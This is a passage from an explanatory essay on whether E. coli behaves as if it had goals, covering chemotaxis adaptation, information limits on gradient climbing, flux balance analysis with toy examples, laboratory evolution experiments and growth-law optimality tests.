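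If the cell makes twice as much CheR, *R* rises to 0.4 and *a*₀ rises from a third to a half. The cell tumbles more often and adapts faster, but it still returns exactly to its new resting level after every change. The model therefore predicts that protein levels affect the resting level and the adaptation time, but not the exactness of adaptation. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by changing how much CheR the cells made. The cells still adapted, and Rao and colleagues report that the resting level and the adaptation time are sensitive to protein levels in experiments as well as in the model. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006) also note in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* that cells with more CheR adapt faster.

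This success came from a simplified description of the mechanism. Barkai and Leibler had to know that cells adapt and to guess which receptors the enzymes act on, but they did not have to know anything about food. The loop holds the activity of CheA constant, so an engineer who saw only this loop would conclude that its purpose was to keep a third of the receptors active, not to find food. A cell that has reached a rich, even supply of attractant goes back to tumbling as often as a cell that has found none.

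The control-theory reading infers what the system must contain from what it achieves. According to Rao and colleagues, adaptation that survives changes in protein levels requires integral feedback. They also simulated a mechanism without methylation that adapts precisely, but only for particular parameter values. Someone who knew that *E. coli* adapts robustly could therefore have predicted that some molecule in the cell keeps a running total. This prediction is based on function, but the function is keeping an enzyme's activity steady, which is very different from finding food.

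The connection with food becomes clear when the concentration keeps rising. Let *s* be the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration, so that *s* = 0.01 per second means a rise of 1% per second. In the model above, methylation can keep pace with a steady rise only if *m* grows at the rate *s*/ln 2. Putting this into the feedback equation gives

*a* = *a*₀ − *s*/(*k* ln 2).

The activity of CheA is now below its resting level by an amount proportional to *s*. So the loop that cancels a constant background also measures how fast the concentration is rising, a measurement the cell needs to climb a gradient. Andrews and colleagues therefore suggest viewing robust perfect adaptation as a consequence of robust sensing over time. On this view, the goal explains why selection would keep such a loop, which the equation for *m* cannot explain.

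### How little information a cell needs

In their 2021 study, Mattingly and colleagues started from the task. They described a swimmer that runs and tumbles, left out all the molecules, and worked out how fast it could climb a gradient if it received only a given amount of information about its surroundings. They found that the useful information is about *s*, the relative rate of change at this moment, and not about the concentration itself. They also derived a limit on speed:

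*v*/*v*₀ ≤ *F* √(ln 2 × *I*/12*D*).

Here *v* is the cell's average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ is its swimming speed, and *I* is the rate at which information reaches its behaviour, in bits per second. *D* measures how quickly collisions with water molecules turn the cell, and *F* depends on how the cell tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, four times the information only doubles the cell's maximum speed up the gradient.

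Mattingly and colleagues then measured each quantity in real cells. They tracked free-swimming cells to measure the changes in concentration they meet. They fixed other cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, and followed CheA's activity using fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuates when the concentration is constant. From these measurements they calculated how much information CheA's activity carries. They then compared the fastest climbing speed that much information allows with the speeds of cells in four gradients. The values below come from the straight-line and quadratic fits to their data.

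| Steepness (change in the logarithm of the concentration per millimetre) | Information (bits per second) | Climbing speed (micrometres per second) | Share of swimming speed | Limit for that information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.86 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 1.72 | 7.6% | 11.5% |

Cells climb at about 66% of the limit, give or take five percentage points. To know before every tumble whether the concentration is rising or falling, a cell would need one bit of information per run, or about one bit per second. It gets roughly a hundredth of that. A person guessing between "rising" and "falling" with a hundredth of a bit would be right at best about 56 times in 100. Berg's word "deciding" is therefore fair only if a decision can be barely better than a coin toss. The cell makes progress because it repeats this process thousands of times.

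Without a task, there would be no such limit and no way to say which information is relevant. A simulation of the receptors and motors could have produced the climbing speeds, perhaps more accurately, but it would not have shown that they are two thirds of what is possible. However, the goal did not predict the figure of 66%, since a cell that reached only 5% would also have been within the limit. To expect a high figure, one has to assume that natural selection has pushed cells to use their information well, which might have turned out to be wrong.

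### Why the cell gets so little

A similar assumption about sensing did turn out to be wrong. In 1977 Howard Berg and the physicist Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if it made perfect use of every molecule that reached it. They found that such a cell could detect the change over a single run in a typical gradient, and concluded that the machinery of chemotaxis is nearly optimal. Mora and Wingreen (2010) later extended the calculation to concentrations that change steadily, as they do for a swimming cell.

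The 2024 study by Mattingly and colleagues compared this physical limit with the information in CheA's activity. In very shallow gradients, cells encode at best about 1.4% of the information that arriving molecules carry about *s*. The share rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient in the study, but not because cells count molecules any better there. The signal in a steep gradient is so clear that even a perfect sensor gains little from counting more molecules, so a poor sensor can partly catch up. Since the speed limit grows with the square root of the information, a cell with perfect sensing could in principle climb a shallow gradient about eight times as fast.

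Most of the information is lost inside the cell. According to the 2021 measurements, a sudden 10% rise in attractant changes CheA's activity by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.23% rise over a one-second run in the gentlest gradient should therefore change it by about 0.004. The activity also fluctuates by itself, with a standard deviation of 0.092, more than twenty times as much. Because these fluctuations are slow, they shift the activity less within a single second, but typically still by nearly ten times as much as the signal does. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on the work, adds that the pathway loses information because it cannot follow very fast changes and because adaptation erases part of the signal.

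Someone who reasoned only from the goal and the physics would therefore have overestimated the cell's sensing ability by a factor of up to a hundred. They also wouldn't have expected *E. coli* to pack its receptors into dense clusters, because, as Mattingly and colleagues point out, a cell whose sensing was limited by the number of molecules reaching it would do best to spread its receptors evenly over its surface.

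Other bacteria may not be much closer to the limit. In *Bacteria push the limits of chemotactic precision to navigate dynamic chemical gradients*, Brumley, Carrara and colleagues (2019) estimated that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about six of it. Mattingly and colleagues object that this calculation let the ideal cell count molecules for only 0.1 seconds at a time, while a real cell holds its course for about 0.45 seconds and could count throughout. The best possible precision grows with the cube of the counting time, so the correction puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit.

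*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) treats the low figure for *E. coli* as a challenge to a long-standing view, and Mattingly and colleagues suggest several explanations for the figure. The clusters may be necessary to amplify weak signals but may also add noise. Cells need several kinds of receptor, and mixing them weakens the response to any one chemical. Better sensing may take more energy than it is worth, or selection may favor another ability, such as staying near a peak after finding it. Laboratory strains have also been through experiments that selected for migration in steep gradients, where poor sensing is good enough.

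Some of these explanations still treat the cell as optimal but change what it is supposed to optimise. This is reasonable, though if researchers can add a cost or a second goal whenever a prediction fails, the goal can no longer be used to predict anything. Mattingly and colleagues propose narrowing the choice by looking for individual cells or mutants that come much closer to the physical limit. If some do, the chemistry allows better sensing, and costs or competing goals must be limiting the typical cell.

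### Which response is best?

Explanations based on goals have been more successful for the shape of the cell's response to a brief pulse of attractant. The cell first tumbles less than usual and then, for several seconds, slightly more than usual. In the formula that Mattingly and colleagues use for the response of CheA, the two phases cancel exactly. A constant background is equivalent to an endless series of pulses, so its total effect is also zero, which is again perfect adaptation. Segall, Block and Berg published measurements of the response in 1986, and theorists have since tried to derive its shape from what the cell needs to achieve.

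Clark and Grant (2005), in *The bacterial chemotactic response reflects a compromise between transient and steady-state behavior*, judged possible responses by two criteria. In the short run a cell should climb gradients, and in the long run it should gather where attractant is most concentrated. A response that is good at one is bad at the other. When they combined the two criteria, the best response closely resembled the measured one.

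Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola treated chemotaxis as a game against a hostile opponent. Suppose one way of responding collects 10 units of attractant in one environment and none in another, while a second way collects 4 and 3. The second is the "maximin" choice because its worst result is better. *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* (Vergassola, 2009) reports that the measured response is also the maximin choice, guaranteeing the highest minimum uptake in any possible pattern of attractant. In a later abstract, *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, Vergassola suggests that the need to cope with unpredictable surroundings drove the evolution of adaptation, whereas the usual explanation is that adaptation lets cells work over a wide range of concentrations.

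Both derivations get the response mainly from the goal, and neither depends on how methylation operates. A model of the proteins would reproduce the response without showing that it is best at anything. But the response had been measured about two decades before the derivations, so Clark and Grant already knew the answer when they chose their criteria, as did Celani and Vergassola when they chose their rule. Andrews and colleagues also derived a broadly similar response from another goal, filtering out noise. The curve is therefore weak evidence for any one of these goals, since several of them lead to roughly the same result.

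The goal of reaching attractant does not determine the response either. In *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017) simulated a "speculator" that compares the present concentration with a long-term average. It tumbles persistently, and so stays where it is, when the present concentration is higher, and swims away when it is lower. Where nutrients are patchy but change slowly, the speculator does as well as *E. coli*, and its behaviour matches that of the bacterium *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* growing with oxygen.

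In *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, simulated cells evolved a response that is nearly the reverse of *E. coli*'s. They did not adapt, and they tumbled more when attractant increased. This sounds like a way to miss food, but it works, because a cell that tumbles constantly hardly moves. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* reports that real *E. coli* cells are almost stationary when their motors turn clockwise about 90% of the time. The simulated cells slowed down wherever attractant was plentiful and so gathered there. The simulation may have favoured such responses because they are easier to evolve, or because its environments suited them, but it shows that a cell can reach food without adapting. To get from the goal to *E. coli*'s actual response, one also has to know or guess what environments its ancestors lived in. (The goal itself is only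 approximately "food", since *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* notes that an attractant need not be anything the cell can digest.)

### The same task with different wiring

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, climbs gradients by running and tumbling in nearly the same way as *E. coli*. The two lineages probably separated more than a billion years ago. They share five of the main chemotaxis proteins, and CheR and CheB from either species work in the other. But Rao and colleagues show that the proteins play different roles in the two species.

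| | *E. coli* | *B. subtilis* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of attractant on CheA | slows it down | speeds it up |
| Effect of phosphorylated CheY | more tumbles | more runs |
| Cells without CheY | only run | only tumble |
| Cells without CheR | only run | run and tumble, but adapt imprecisely |
| Form of the memory | total methylation | difference in methylation between two sites |

The first reversal alone would send the cell away from its food, but the motors of *B. subtilis* also respond to CheY in the opposite way, so the two reversals cancel.

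The memory also works differently in *B. subtilis*. A methyl group at one site on a receptor makes CheA more active, and a methyl group at another site makes it less active. In Rao and colleagues' model, the difference in methylation between the two sites has the same role as total methylation in *E. coli* and obeys an equation of the same form. Both species therefore use integral feedback, but with different chemical quantities as the running total. Rao and colleagues compare this to running the same software in different machine code on two kinds of computer.

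Here a biologist can predict more accurately from the task than from a sketch of *E. coli*'s mechanism. Suppose she knows *E. coli* well and finds the same genes in *B. subtilis*. If she assumes that the genes are wired the same way, she will wrongly expect cells without CheY to run all the time. If she assumes only that *B. subtilis* has to climb gradients and is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends, she will expect it to compare them over time. If she also assumes that it adapts, she will expect rising attractant to lengthen its runs. Both of these expectations are correct, although she could not tell from the task which protein does what.

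Rao and colleagues required their *B. subtilis* model to adapt robustly when they built it, so its robustness is not fully independent evidence for a shared control strategy. They also inferred many of the model's interactions from mutants without direct confirmation, and the model does not reproduce how methylation changes just after a stimulus. But the gene-deletion results do not depend on the model, and they are enough to show that two different circuits can do the same job.

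*B. subtilis* also has two feedback loops that *E. coli* lacks. In the models, these loops keep its resting level of phosphorylated CheY steady when protein levels vary, whereas the resting level in *E. coli* changes. Both species have the goal of climbing gradients, so that goal cannot explain the difference. Rao and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to where the bacteria live, *E. coli* in the gut and *B. subtilis* in soil, but they say that settling this would require studying those environments.

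## Does E. coli behave as if it maximised its growth?

Biologists who want to give the whole cell a single goal usually choose growth, because a bacterium's ancestors all multiplied. A method based on this goal predicts the rates of thousands of chemical reactions at once. Researchers have compared its predictions with measured reaction rates, the effects of deleting genes, and bacteria that evolved in the laboratory.

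The method is flux balance analysis. A flux is the rate at which a reaction turns its starting materials into products. The modeller lists the reactions that the cell can carry out, and a computer finds the fluxes that

maximise *c*·*v* subject to *Sv* = 0 and *l* ≤ *v* ≤ *u*.

- *v* is the list of fluxes, one for each reaction.
- *S*, the stoichiometric matrix, has a row for each substance and a column for each reaction. Each entry is the number of molecules of the substance that the reaction makes, with a minus sign if the reaction uses them up.
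- *Sv* = 0 means that the cell makes every substance exactly as fast as it uses it, so nothing piles up or runs out.
- *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest possible fluxes for each reaction, such as the fastest rate at which the cell can take up sugar.
- *c* contains the weight of each reaction in the objective function *c*·*v*.

*misosoup* (2026), which describes a tool for modelling communities of microbes, names two central assumptions of the method: the cell optimises something, such as its growth rate, and its metabolism is in a steady state. To represent growth, modellers add an artificial "biomass reaction" that uses up amino acids, fats and other components in the proportions a new cell needs. To maximise growth, they give this reaction a weight of 1 and every other reaction a weight of 0. Modellers choose what to maximise according to their purpose. *A Genome-Scale Metabolic Model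 of Marine Heterotroph Vibrio splendidus Strain 1A01* uses biomass production to simulate growth, but switches to the production of ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work, when estimating the energy the cell needs for upkeep.

### A toy cell

Suppose that a cell can take up at most 10 glucose and 30 oxygen molecules in some unit of time. Respiration turns 1 glucose and 6 oxygen into 30 ATP. Fermentation turns 1 glucose into 2 ATP and needs no oxygen. If we ignore waste products, the stoichiometric matrix is:

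| | Glucose uptake | Oxygen uptake | Respiration | Fermentation | ATP use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| ATP | 0 | 0 | 30 | 2 | −1 |

The first row, for example, requires glucose uptake to equal respiration plus fermentation. If the objective is to supply as much ATP as possible, *c* is 1 for ATP use and 0 for everything else. Many combinations of fluxes satisfy the constraints:

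| Respiration | Fermentation | Glucose used | Oxygen used | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 104 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 160 |

Respiration makes far more ATP from each glucose than fermentation does. The cell therefore makes the most ATP, 160, when it respires 5 glucose, the most its oxygen allows, and ferments the other 5. Every row of the table satisfies the constraints, so the objective is needed to select the last one.

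This calculation did not use the speed of any enzyme. *Design Constraints on a Synthetic Metabolism* explains that flux balance analysis requires data on what each reaction consumes and produces, but not on its kinetics. That makes it practical for networks of thousands of reactions whose speeds nobody has measured. However, the two uptake limits partly take the place of reaction speeds, and the modeller has to measure or assume them.

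The solution also shows how the cell should respond when conditions change. If *G* is the glucose limit and *O* the oxygen limit, the maximum ATP yield is 2*G* + (14/3)*O*, as long as there are fewer than six oxygen molecules for each glucose. In that range, one more oxygen molecule adds about 4.7 ATP, and one more glucose adds 2. Above six oxygen molecules per glucose, a cell that maximises ATP does not ferment.

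### Evolution on glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, tested whether real cells behave as predicted by a much larger, existing model of *E. coli* metabolism, which maximised growth. They measured how fast cultures grew and took up oxygen and a carbon source at various temperatures and concentrations. They then compared the results with the model without adjusting it to fit.

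For each carbon source, the model has a best ratio of oxygen to food, called the "line of optimality", which would be six to one in the toy cell. Cells that take up less oxygen than this release partly used food, mostly as acetate, and those that take up more lose energy to reactions that undo each other. On malate, the measured cells were on the line and grew at the predicted rate. On glucose, they were on the line or slightly to the low-oxygen side, and they did release acetate. On glycerol, they were scattered far from the line on the high-oxygen side.

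Ibarra and colleagues suggested that this strain had never had to compete for survival on glycerol alone. This explanation, which might otherwise have been just an excuse for a failed prediction, implies that selection on glycerol should bring the cells to the line. To test this, they grew two cultures on glycerol at 30 °C for 40 days, or about 700 generations, regularly moving some cells to fresh medium while they were still growing fast. The growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, so the doubling time fell from about three hours to an hour and a quarter. Both cultures ended up near the same point on the line, by somewhat different paths, and another 300 generations made no further difference. A third culture, at 37 °C, grew about 30% faster by the end and also reached the line.

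This prediction could easily have failed if the cells had evolved to grow faster by taking up more glycerol and continuing to waste it, or if the two cultures had stopped in different places. The prediction is about how well cells use what they take up, not how fast they can grow. Cells on malate started on the line, and after 500 generations they grew about a fifth faster because they took up malate and oxygen faster, but they were still on the line. The growth rate at which the glycerol cultures levelled off isn't an absolute limit either. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* reports strains that reached 0.64 per hour on glycerol, and others that reached 0.74 after evolving with a chemical that causes mutations.

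The model also does not predict which mutations will take the cells to the line. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the same few mutations recur in cells grown on glycerol. They affect RNA polymerase and glycerol kinase, an enzyme that processes glycerol, and some raise fitness by 30 to 80% in one step. In cells grown on lactate, however, Conrad, Joyce and colleagues (2009) found a wide range of genetic adaptations, described in *Whole-genome resequencing of Escherichia coli K-12 MG1655 undergoing short-term laboratory evolution*. A biologist can use the goal to predict where a culture will end up, but has to sequence the cells to find out what has changed inside them.

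### The price of a protein

The same reasoning works for a single set of proteins. *E. coli* needs the lac proteins to take up and break down lactose, the sugar in milk. Making them costs energy and materials, which is a waste if there is no lactose. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* writes the growth rate as

*g* = *g*₀ − *η*(*Z*) + *B*(*Z*, *L*),

where *g*₀ is the growth rate that other nutrients support, *Z* is the amount of lac protein, *L* is the concentration of lactose, *η* is the cost of the proteins and *B* is their benefit.

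Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a level of *Z* slows growth by 2*Z*² percent and, when lactose is plentiful, also speeds it up by 4*Z* percent. Growth is then fastest at *Z* = 1, where the cell gains 4% and loses 2%. If lactose becomes scarcer and the gain falls to 2*Z* percent, the best level is 0.5. A cell that stayed at 1 would get no net gain, because the two effects would cancel out. Without lactose, the best level is zero.

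Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, measured how much making the protein slowed growth and how much using it sped growth up. From these measurements, they calculated the expression level that would maximise growth at different concentrations of lactose, then let cells evolve at those concentrations. Within a few hundred generations, the cells evolved to the predicted levels. Because Dekel and Alon had measured both effects before the cells evolved, they did not infer the objective from the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

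Lactose complicates such measurements because it both switches on the lac genes and feeds the cell. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* describes a way to separate these effects, using one chemical that switches the genes on but is not food, and another that is food but does not switch them on. The experimenters could then set the amount of protein and see which amount gave the fastest growth. Researchers have done similar experiments with other proteins. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* reports that *E. coli* grows fastest when it makes its usual amount of ATPase, an enzyme complex that produces ATP.

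In the evolution experiments, however, the researchers largely imposed the goal. They kept moving cells to fresh medium, which allows faster-growing lineages to take over. The experiments show that *E. coli* can quickly evolve to resemble a growth-maximiser when selection favours fast growth, and that biologists can calculate what such a cell will look like. They do not show that selection mainly favoured growth in its ancestors in the gut.

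### What gene deletions test

The most impressive-looking numbers for flux balance analysis come from gene deletions. Weaver, Keseler and colleagues (2014), in *A Genome-Scale Metabolic Flux Model of Escherichia coli K-12*, built a model with 1,445 genes and 2,286 reactions. They deleted each gene in the model, checked whether the cell could still grow, and compared the model's predictions with the results of real deletions. The model was right for 95.2% of the genes. It made 70 wrong predictions on glucose and 80 on glycerol. It was also right about 80.7% of 431 growth media.

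As evidence that E. coli maximises its growth, these results are weaker than they seem. Most genes are not essential, so a model that predicted every gene to be dispensable would also score well. More fundamentally, the test checks only whether the cell grows. In the toy cell, deleting respiration cuts the maximum from 160 ATP to 20, while deleting both reactions cuts it to zero. Only the second cell would count as dead, and it would be dead whatever it maximised. A real cell that reached only a tenth of its maximum growth would pass the test, just as a cell growing at its maximum would.

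Correct predictions about deletions therefore show mainly that the list of reactions and the recipe for biomass are right. They also give limited support to the assumption of optimality, because if the model predicts a route around a missing enzyme and the cell survives, its regulation must have allowed it to use that route. Researchers have to measure the fluxes to find out whether cells use the *best* route.

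### One goal or several

Researchers can estimate fluxes by feeding cells glucose that contains heavy carbon atoms (carbon-13) and tracing which molecules the atoms end up in. They can then calculate the fluxes that would be best for various objectives and see which are closest to the estimates. Several objectives besides growth are reasonable. Chiu and Segrè (2008) mention maximising ATP yield, which assumes that evolution favours efficient use of energy, and minimising the total flux through the network, which assumes that evolution favours efficient use of enzymes.

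*Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) compared 11 objectives, combined with eight optional constraints, under six conditions. No single objective described the fluxes in all of them. When nutrients were scarce, maximising the total yield of ATP or biomass described the fluxes best. When glucose was plentiful, the best objective was maximising ATP yield relative to flux, which favours making ATP with little flux through the network.

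In a larger comparison, *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues, 2012) tested 54 objectives against 44 measured sets of fluxes. Five objectives fitted under some conditions. No single objective or pair fitted all 44 sets, but a combination of three did: high ATP yield, high biomass yield and low total flux.

When a cell has several objectives, usually no single set of fluxes is best for all of them. A set of fluxes is Pareto optimal if the cell can't do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose the toy cell has two objectives, total ATP and ATP per glucose.

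| Respiration | Fermentation | Total ATP | ATP per glucose | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 160 | 16 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | 154 | 22 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 150 | 30 | yes |
| 3 | 7 | 104 | 10.4 | no |

The cell in the last row could do better on both objectives by respiring more. Adding the second objective raised the number of optimal rows in the table from one to three. Each additional objective makes it easier for a cell to count as optimal, so a good fit is weaker evidence that cells maximise those objectives.

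To check whether almost any set of fluxes would fit their three objectives, Schuetz and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets that obeyed the mass balance. The measured sets were much closer to the Pareto optimum than the random ones, even after the team excluded random sets with wasteful cycles or a very low biomass yield. Eight other kinds of bacteria were also close to the optimum, while several mutants of *B. subtilis* with strongly altered fluxes were significantly further away. The team had picked the three objectives because they fitted the *E. coli* data, which partly guaranteed the fit to those data, but had not picked them to fit the other species.

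The cells were close to the optimum but not exactly at it, and the theory allows a wide range of fluxes at that distance. In cells growing with plenty of glucose and oxygen, for instance, one reaction could have had a flux anywhere between 3 and 11 millimoles per gram of cells per hour. Yet the 18 *E. coli* strains clustered around a particular value. Schuetz and colleagues proposed that cells keep their fluxes at values that need little adjustment when conditions change.

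To test this, the team used a population that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. It had split into two types, one that grew slowly on glucose but switched quickly to acetate, and one that grew fast on glucose but switched slowly. If the proposal was right, the fast switchers should have similar fluxes on both foods. Measurements of 15 clones showed that the fast switchers needed smaller readjustments between glucose and acetate, while the slow switchers needed larger ones than their ancestor. The two types did not differ significantly in conditions the population had not evolved in.

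The University of Groningen, where one of the researchers worked, titled its news item about the study "Bacteria: masters of compromise". The word "compromise" fits in that the three objectives conflict and the measured cells are near the best trade-offs between them. But flux measurements do not show that anything inside the cell represents the objectives or weighs them against each other.

### Sugars on which the cell grows too slowly

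A cell may use glycerol poorly only because it has had little exposure to it. But *E. coli* sometimes has all the parts it needs to grow faster and sets them at the wrong level, which is a more serious problem for the idea that it maximises its growth.

When *E. coli* grows slowly because its food is poor, it makes more of the enzymes that take up and break down carbon compounds. The amount falls roughly linearly as the growth rate rises, a relationship biologists call a growth law. Another growth law links faster growth to more ribosomes. Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014) argued in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis* that such laws emerge from regulation that guides the cell to optimal growth.

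A simple model shows why that idea is attractive. Suppose that a fraction *C* of the cell's protein handles carbon and the rest, 1 − *C*, makes new protein. The carbon supply limits growth to a rate of *βC*, where *β* is higher for better food, and the protein-making machinery limits it to 1 − *C*. The cell grows at the lower of these two rates, so it grows fastest when they are equal, at *C* = 1/(1 + *β*). Its growth rate is then 1 − *C*. If the cell always grows as fast as it can, plotting its growth rate against *C* for different foods gives a straight line, as the growth law describes.

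However, a cell can follow the growth law without maximising its growth, because a cell with too many carbon enzymes also grows at the rate 1 − *C*. If *β* is 4, the best *C* is 0.2, which gives a growth rate of 0.8. A cell that keeps *C* at 0.5 grows at 0.5, which is on the same line, even though it could grow 60% faster.

In *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017) tested whether *E. coli* regulates its carbon enzymes in the way that gives the fastest growth. When the cell runs short of carbon, the level of a small molecule called cAMP rises and activates a protein called CRP, which turns on the enzymes' genes. The team deleted the genes for making and breaking down cAMP, then added different amounts of cAMP to the medium. This let them control CRP activity, find the level that gave the fastest growth, and compare it with the level in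 normal cells.

On lactose, normal cells grew within 3% of the maximum. When an inhibitor slowed the uptake of lactose, the level of CRP activity that gave the fastest growth shifted, and the cells' own CRP activity shifted with it. On maltose, arabinose, sorbitol and glucose, growth was within 5% of the maximum. But on pyruvate, glycerol and galactose, cells could have grown 20% to 100% faster with less CRP activity. Growth on all eight carbon sources fitted the growth law.

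The team then explained the failures with a model of the feedback loop. In the model, cells can reach the best level for any quality of food if the amount of uptake enzyme is proportional to CRP activity and certain other settings match. This proportionality fails for the glycerol and pyruvate genes because cells make some of the enzymes even without cAMP, and for the galactose genes because they are most active at an intermediate level of cAMP.

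If this explanation is right, an experimenter should be able to create or remove the fault. Towbin and colleagues gave cells an extra supply of sorbitol enzymes that did not depend on CRP, and growth on sorbitol was no longer optimal. Deleting a repressor of the galactose genes removed the peak and made growth on galactose optimal. These predictions are among the best in this area. They came from combining a description of the goal, which defines what counts as a fault, with a description of the circuit, which alone explains why the fault appears with galactose and not with maltose.

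Towbin and colleagues call the cell's rule a "practical heuristic", a rule of thumb that often works and sometimes fails. They suggest that the faulty circuits may help in other conditions. The galactose circuit switches on faster, which would help if the food supply changes often, and keeping a supply of pyruvate enzymes lets a cell use pyruvate together with lactose. They confirmed that adding pyruvate speeds up growth on lactose, while adding sorbitol does not.

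### The objective inside the whole-cell model

Whole-cell models can still rely on such reasoning, even though they simulate the chemistry directly. The metabolism module in Macklin and colleagues' whole-cell model of *E. coli* is a form of flux balance analysis. The function it minimises penalises departures from measured enzyme rates and from target concentrations of the cell's small molecules.

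Like the toy cell, the module needs an objective because mass balance allows many sets of fluxes, and nobody has measured enough enzymes to calculate the right one from chemistry alone. This objective does not include maximising growth. Its first part is a statistical device for staying close to data, and hardly a goal of the cell. The second is more like a goal, because it keeps the simulated cell's concentrations steady without simulating all the feedback that does this in a real cell. With better measurements, ordinary rate equations could in principle replace both parts. For now, a central part of the most detailed simulation of *E. coli* depends on the programmers' assumption about what the outcome should be.

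Other large models include goals more explicitly. *An integrative, multi-scale, genome-wide model reveals the phenotypic landscape of Escherichia coli* (Carrera, Estrela and colleagues, 2014) combined gene expression, signalling and metabolism in one model, using flux balance analysis for the metabolism. When the model included both the benefits and the burden of gene expression, the correlation between predicted and measured growth was 0.84. With only the benefits included, it was 0.76.

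### Can an objective always be chosen to fit?

A sceptic could say that none of this is surprising, since a modeller who is free to choose the objective can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Modellers do sometimes choose an objective because it fits the data. *Identification of Metabolic Engineering Targets through Analysis of Optimal and Sub-Optimal Routes* gives ATP production 20 times the weight of biomass for *E. coli*, because ATP production had explained measured fluxes in several mutants. This is sensible for an engineer who wants accurate predictions, but the fit to such fluxes is then no evidence that the cell "wants" ATP 20 times more than biomass.

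The toy cell shows how much freedom the modeller has in choosing an objective. Suppose we observe 5 units each of respiration and fermentation. If each unit of respiration is worth *a* and each unit of fermentation is worth *b*, the observed fluxes are the best possible whenever *a* ≥ *b* ≥ 0. The true values, 30 and 2, satisfy this condition, but so do 3 and 2, or 7 and 1. We can rule out objectives in which fermentation is worth more than respiration, but many others remain. If the cell instead used 3 units of respiration and 2 of fermentation, leaving both glucose and oxygen unused, its fluxes would be optimal only if *a* and *b* were both zero.

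Researchers have turned this backward reasoning into a method. *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* looks for the weighted combination of fluxes whose maximisation best explains *E. coli* data with and without oxygen. *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* describes the whole range of objectives that fit a set of measurements, and applies this method to strains that had evolved in a glucose medium for 50,000 generations in Richard Lenski's laboratory. An earlier analysis had suggested that something other than maximum biomass might describe these strains best. If so, even very long selection in a simple environment need not produce a cell that fits the textbook objective. But that analysis had tried only a few alternatives, so a search over all of them is useful.

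The sceptic's charge has much less force against predictions that researchers made before they saw the result. Ibarra and colleagues calculated the line of optimality before the glycerol cultures reached it, and Dekel and Alon calculated the best levels of lac protein from separate measurements. Schuetz and colleagues said in advance how the fast switchers should differ, and their test could have shown no difference. But these predictions concern simple laboratory conditions. Panikov (2021), in *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, complains that researchers test genome-scale models almost entirely on steady, exponential growth and neglect stress resistance as an objective.

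When a cell grows more slowly than it could, a biologist can say that it gives up growth for stress resistance, and experiments can test that explanation. *Glucose becomes one of the worst carbon sources for E.coli* describes cells whose only source of nitrogen is a poor one, such as the amino acid proline. These cells grow more slowly on glucose than on sugars that are normally worse, yet they still use glucose first. The cause appears to be too little cAMP. When the researchers raised the cAMP level, the cells grew faster with no noticeable loss in stress survival or in the final yield of the culture, so neither stress survival nor yield explains the slow growth. The researchers' explanation is that regulation which works well in most natural conditions can backfire in others.

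## Do simple organisms act as if they held beliefs about what comes next?

People usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs as well as its desires. The best-known candidate for something like a belief in *E. coli* is in the lac operon, a stretch of DNA with three neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together to use lactose. One gene codes for a permease, a membrane protein that brings lactose into the cell, and another codes for the enzyme that splits lactose into glucose and galactose.

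When E. coli has no lactose, a repressor protein sits on the DNA beside the genes for taking up and digesting lactose and blocks them. When lactose arrives, the few enzyme molecules the cell always carries convert some of it into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor, the repressor comes off the DNA, and the cell makes far more of the enzyme and of permease, the protein that brings lactose in. If glucose is available too, the cell uses it first, because glucose hinders the uptake of lactose and keeps the level of cAMP low, a molecule that helps turn on the genes for using other sugars.

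### Beliefs, desires and intentions in the lac operon

In *Putting intentions into cell biochemistry*, Jonker, Snoep and colleagues (2002) point out that such a response is usually calculated by integrating the rate equations of all the reactions involved. The calculation can be enormous, yet its result is often a simple "decision" in response to a signal. They propose modelling the decision directly, with a technique from artificial intelligence that describes a system by its beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In *BDI-modelling of complex intracellular dynamics*, Jonker, Snoep and colleagues (2008) apply the technique to *E. coli*'s responses to lactose, glucose and oxygen.

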